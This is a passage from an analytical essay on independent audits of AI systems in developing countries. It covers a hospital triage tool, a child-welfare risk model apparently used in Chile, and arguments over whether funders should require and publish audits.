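Among the youngest women, the system missed one death. Across the two age groups, it missed 5 of 64 deaths among women and 3 of 80 among men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Low percentages in the last column mean more false alarms, but the auditors also treated them as a sign that the system underestimates women's risk. The system predicted death for 12.9 percent of the youngest women, and 5.5 percent died. Staff should know that alerts about young women are less reliable, but the auditors would have needed records from more of the 40 hospitals to show that the system overlooks these women.

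Other recommendations did not depend on the small sample. The system identified patients by bed number, which could make it easy to work out who they were, and the auditors advised stronger sign-in, encryption and a record of who had looked at the data. They also found that not all hospital staff learned how the system's accuracy varied between groups of patients.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the published audit informed the system's deployer and a regional policy programme, but they give no example of a change to the software. The audit covered version 1.0, created in 2017, so some of its findings may already have been out of date.

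### A score for 3.9 million children

Eticas audited the child-welfare model for a ministry in 2019 and 2020, prompted by the international institution that had funded the system. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard now describe the findings without naming the country.

The details closely match those of Chile's Child Alert System, which *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama 2021) describes using public documents and requests under Chile's transparency law. Both accounts give 280 variables from seven sources, a dataset of about 3.9 million children and a model that predicts separation from the family. This strongly suggests, but doesn't confirm, that they describe the same system.

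The system gives each child a risk score, and childhood offices in pilot areas receive a ranked list. In Chile, staff then offer help to families near the top of the list, who can refuse it. The 3.9 million figure is the size of the dataset, not the number of families the offices contacted.

The auditors' first finding was that the model predicts family separation, although the ministry wanted to find children whose rights were at risk. The developers had tested five possible targets and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Many abused children are never separated from their families, sometimes because no place is available or because the agency never hears of them. The model therefore tends to flag children who resemble the agency's past cases.

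The second finding concerned accuracy. The developers reported a score of 0.94, which is the chance that the model ranks a random child who was later separated above a random child who was not. It does not show how many children the model catches at the level where it raises alerts, which was 73 percent. Separation is also rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. If the system flags the top 5 percent, the results for 100,000 children would be:

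| | Later separated | Not separated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 |

A random list of 5,000 children would include about 15 who were later separated, or 0.3 percent. About 4 percent of the children the model flags would be separated, which is far better than chance but still a small share. Some of the other flagged children may still need help. The developers argued that bias mattered less because a high score led only to voluntary services. Valderrama replies that families who never asked for help may find the contact invasive, and that the consent form did not explain the scoring.

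The audit also found large differences between groups. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times more likely to get a high-risk prediction. The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Indigenous children received higher scores even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. A difference in scores does not by itself prove that the model is wrong about a group, since the real risks may differ. But many migrant children lack a national identity number, so the records needed to check their scores may not exist. The system also scored children aged 16 and 17, although the developers had not trained it on anyone that age.

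Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations. If the system is Chile's, some of its problems became public even though the report was kept secret. By March 2021 Valderrama had described the doubtful target, the missing age group, the shortage of data on fathers and the bias towards poorer families. The public did not get the auditors' measurements or proposed fixes.

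### Is money the main obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of audits to a lack of funding rather than capacity, because the supply of auditors follows demand. Their best evidence is the 13 assessments with GIZ, which small teams completed on modest budgets. In Uganda, for instance, the assessors advised a project that estimates coffee yields from photographs to include more women in its training data and to remove farmers' identities before releasing any records. Such changes are cheap early in a project. However, Galdon Clavell and Magaard give no prices, and they attribute their low costs partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits, which a new firm in Kampala would not have.

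Their own cases also show obstacles that money would not remove. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. The child-welfare audit had funding, skilled staff and broad access to data, but its commissioners kept it private. The examination with the clearest consequence came from a lawsuit, not a funder. Experts examining facial recognition in Buenos Aires found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

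Funders' influence also varies between countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI for development. Brazil's national AI plan alone commits about $4.25 billion from 2024 to 2028, or $850 million a year. A donor's condition would therefore matter much more to a small country that depends on aid than to Brazil, which could pay for many of its own systems.

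### What funders ask for now

Galdon Clavell and Magaard claim that no major funder requires independent evaluation. They support this by noting that the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, the bank's main rules on the harm that projects may cause, does not mention AI. An individual loan agreement could still require an audit.

The IDB has gone further than most funders. It commissioned and published the Robot Laura audit. In 2020 it paid Eticas to screen AI projects for ethical problems, and it later made that screening a standing internal tool. It also published an auditing guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), which can help borrowers who want to audit but does not require anyone to do so. Screening before funding would also miss faults that appear only when auditors compare predictions with results, as they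 did in the child-welfare case.

GIZ's assessments relied on the goodwill of project teams. Teams shared code and data, but following every recommendation earned them no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts or further funding. The assessors found that a farm-advice service in Kenya and India had careful checks on its answers but no structured defences against malicious instructions hidden in text, and no plan for AI accidents. Whether a team fixes such problems depends on its own commitment and budget.

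The Gates Foundation financed the randomised trial of Penda's tool in Nairobi, which provides stronger evidence than most audits do. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Anthropic worth $200 million over four years in grants, Claude credits and technical support. In its announcement, Anthropic promises public benchmarks and ways of evaluating AI in health, education and farming. The announcement does not mention independent evaluation of the funded projects or making it a condition of grants, although the grant agreements may require it.

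Benchmarks could show how well Claude answers questions about malaria, but not whether a clinic's patients recover more often. Anthropic would also be helping to write tests for its own product. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a generation of public services will depend on one company's model and be stranded when the credits end. But the foundation is not tied to a single developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* notes that the foundation also made a $50 million deal with OpenAI in January.

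A condition limited to projects labelled "AI" would miss some important systems. *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (2026) describes development banks paying for data centres and digital identity programmes as well as AI tools, such as one for tax administration in Armenia. A ministry could add a scoring model to a bank-funded identity system years later, after the bank had finished its checks.

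### The precedent of environmental safeguards

For decades, development banks have required borrowers to address potential harms as a condition of their loans. The World Bank requires borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of projects such as dams and roads. Commercial banks adopted similar rules, the Equator Principles, in 2003. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit these rules with creating a profession of environmental and social assessors in developing countries.

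If they are right, the precedent supports their claim that a requirement can create a supply of the experts it calls for. It is weaker evidence that borrowers behaved better, because they cite no comparison of projects with and without the safeguards. A borrower could hire an assessor, file the report and still build the dam as planned. Similarly, an AI condition could produce many audits while few of the problems they find get fixed.

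Figures from other fields are more informative about enforcement. Researchers' compliance with rules on public access to their work rose above 80 percent once funders made grant payments depend on it. Clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after medical journals made registration a condition of publication. In New York City, fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered by a law on auditing hiring software published an audit. Researchers needed the grant or the publication, but most of the employers evidently thought they could ignore the law.

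The same reasoning applies to a ministry with a loan. It has a financial reason to comply if

p × W > C

where W is the money still to come, p is the chance that the funder would really withhold it, and C is what compliance would cost the ministry, including repairs and embarrassment. Suppose a critical audit would cost the ministry $500,000 and it is still owed $2 million. It would comply if it thought the chance of losing the money was above 25 percent. A bank that has never stopped a payment over an AI audit might not be believed, and after the final payment W is zero.

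### Delay, cost and donor control

An audit can delay a useful system. The Robot Laura auditors held their first interviews in March 2021, and the report appeared in December. A hospital that had to wait nine months before every update would be using old software most of the time. The harm to patients from a delay depends on whether the tool works. An earlier study of 60 patients, which the IDB report cites, found that the average time to attend to patients fell from 305 to 280 minutes after Robot Laura was introduced, but the time to prescribe antibiotics did not change significantly. A short check before launch and a full audit during use would reduce the delay but could expose the first patients to faults.

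Audit costs are a greater problem for small projects. If an audit cost $60,000 (an invented figure), it would use 60 percent of a $100,000 grant but only 0.3 percent of a $20 million one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose matching the depth of an evaluation to the system's power over people and including its cost in the project's budget. But a project with a small budget can produce a system with great power over people. The New Zealand research centre CSDA and its Chilean partner began work on a child welfare risk model under a three-month contract, according to CSDA's *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*. A full audit might have cost a large fraction of the contract's value, but it would have been justified because the model was meant to rank millions of children.

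Governments may also resent a foreign lender deciding who inspects their services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want local experts to have the auditing skills, which would help. But in a small country the same institution may both build systems and check them. The Chilean partner, Adolfo Ibáñez University, also houses GobLab, the laboratory that assesses public algorithms. A funder would therefore need rules on conflicts of interest and might have to look for auditors in a neighbouring country.

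Donor control can weaken accountability as well as strengthen it. The funder of the child-welfare system was powerful enough to bring in auditors, but the findings stayed private. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want publication to be guaranteed by contract before anyone knows the results. Some details would still have to be withheld, such as children's records or unfixed security flaws.

The hardest objection is that compliance may end when the grant does, as certification did for many Thai farmers when their donor left. A ministry might publish one audit to release a payment and never commission another, even after replacing the model. A funder could make later loans depend on continued audits, but that would work only while the country still wanted to borrow.

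A national body can keep questioning public institutions about their automated systems after a development funder has left. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) explains that Chile's transparency council issued recommendations in 2024 on what public bodies should publish about their automated decision systems. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026), the council then used Chile's freedom-of-information procedure to question 18 institutions, including about audits, and found gaps in the information. The recommendations are only guidance, but the council can repeat its questions next year without a donor's permission.
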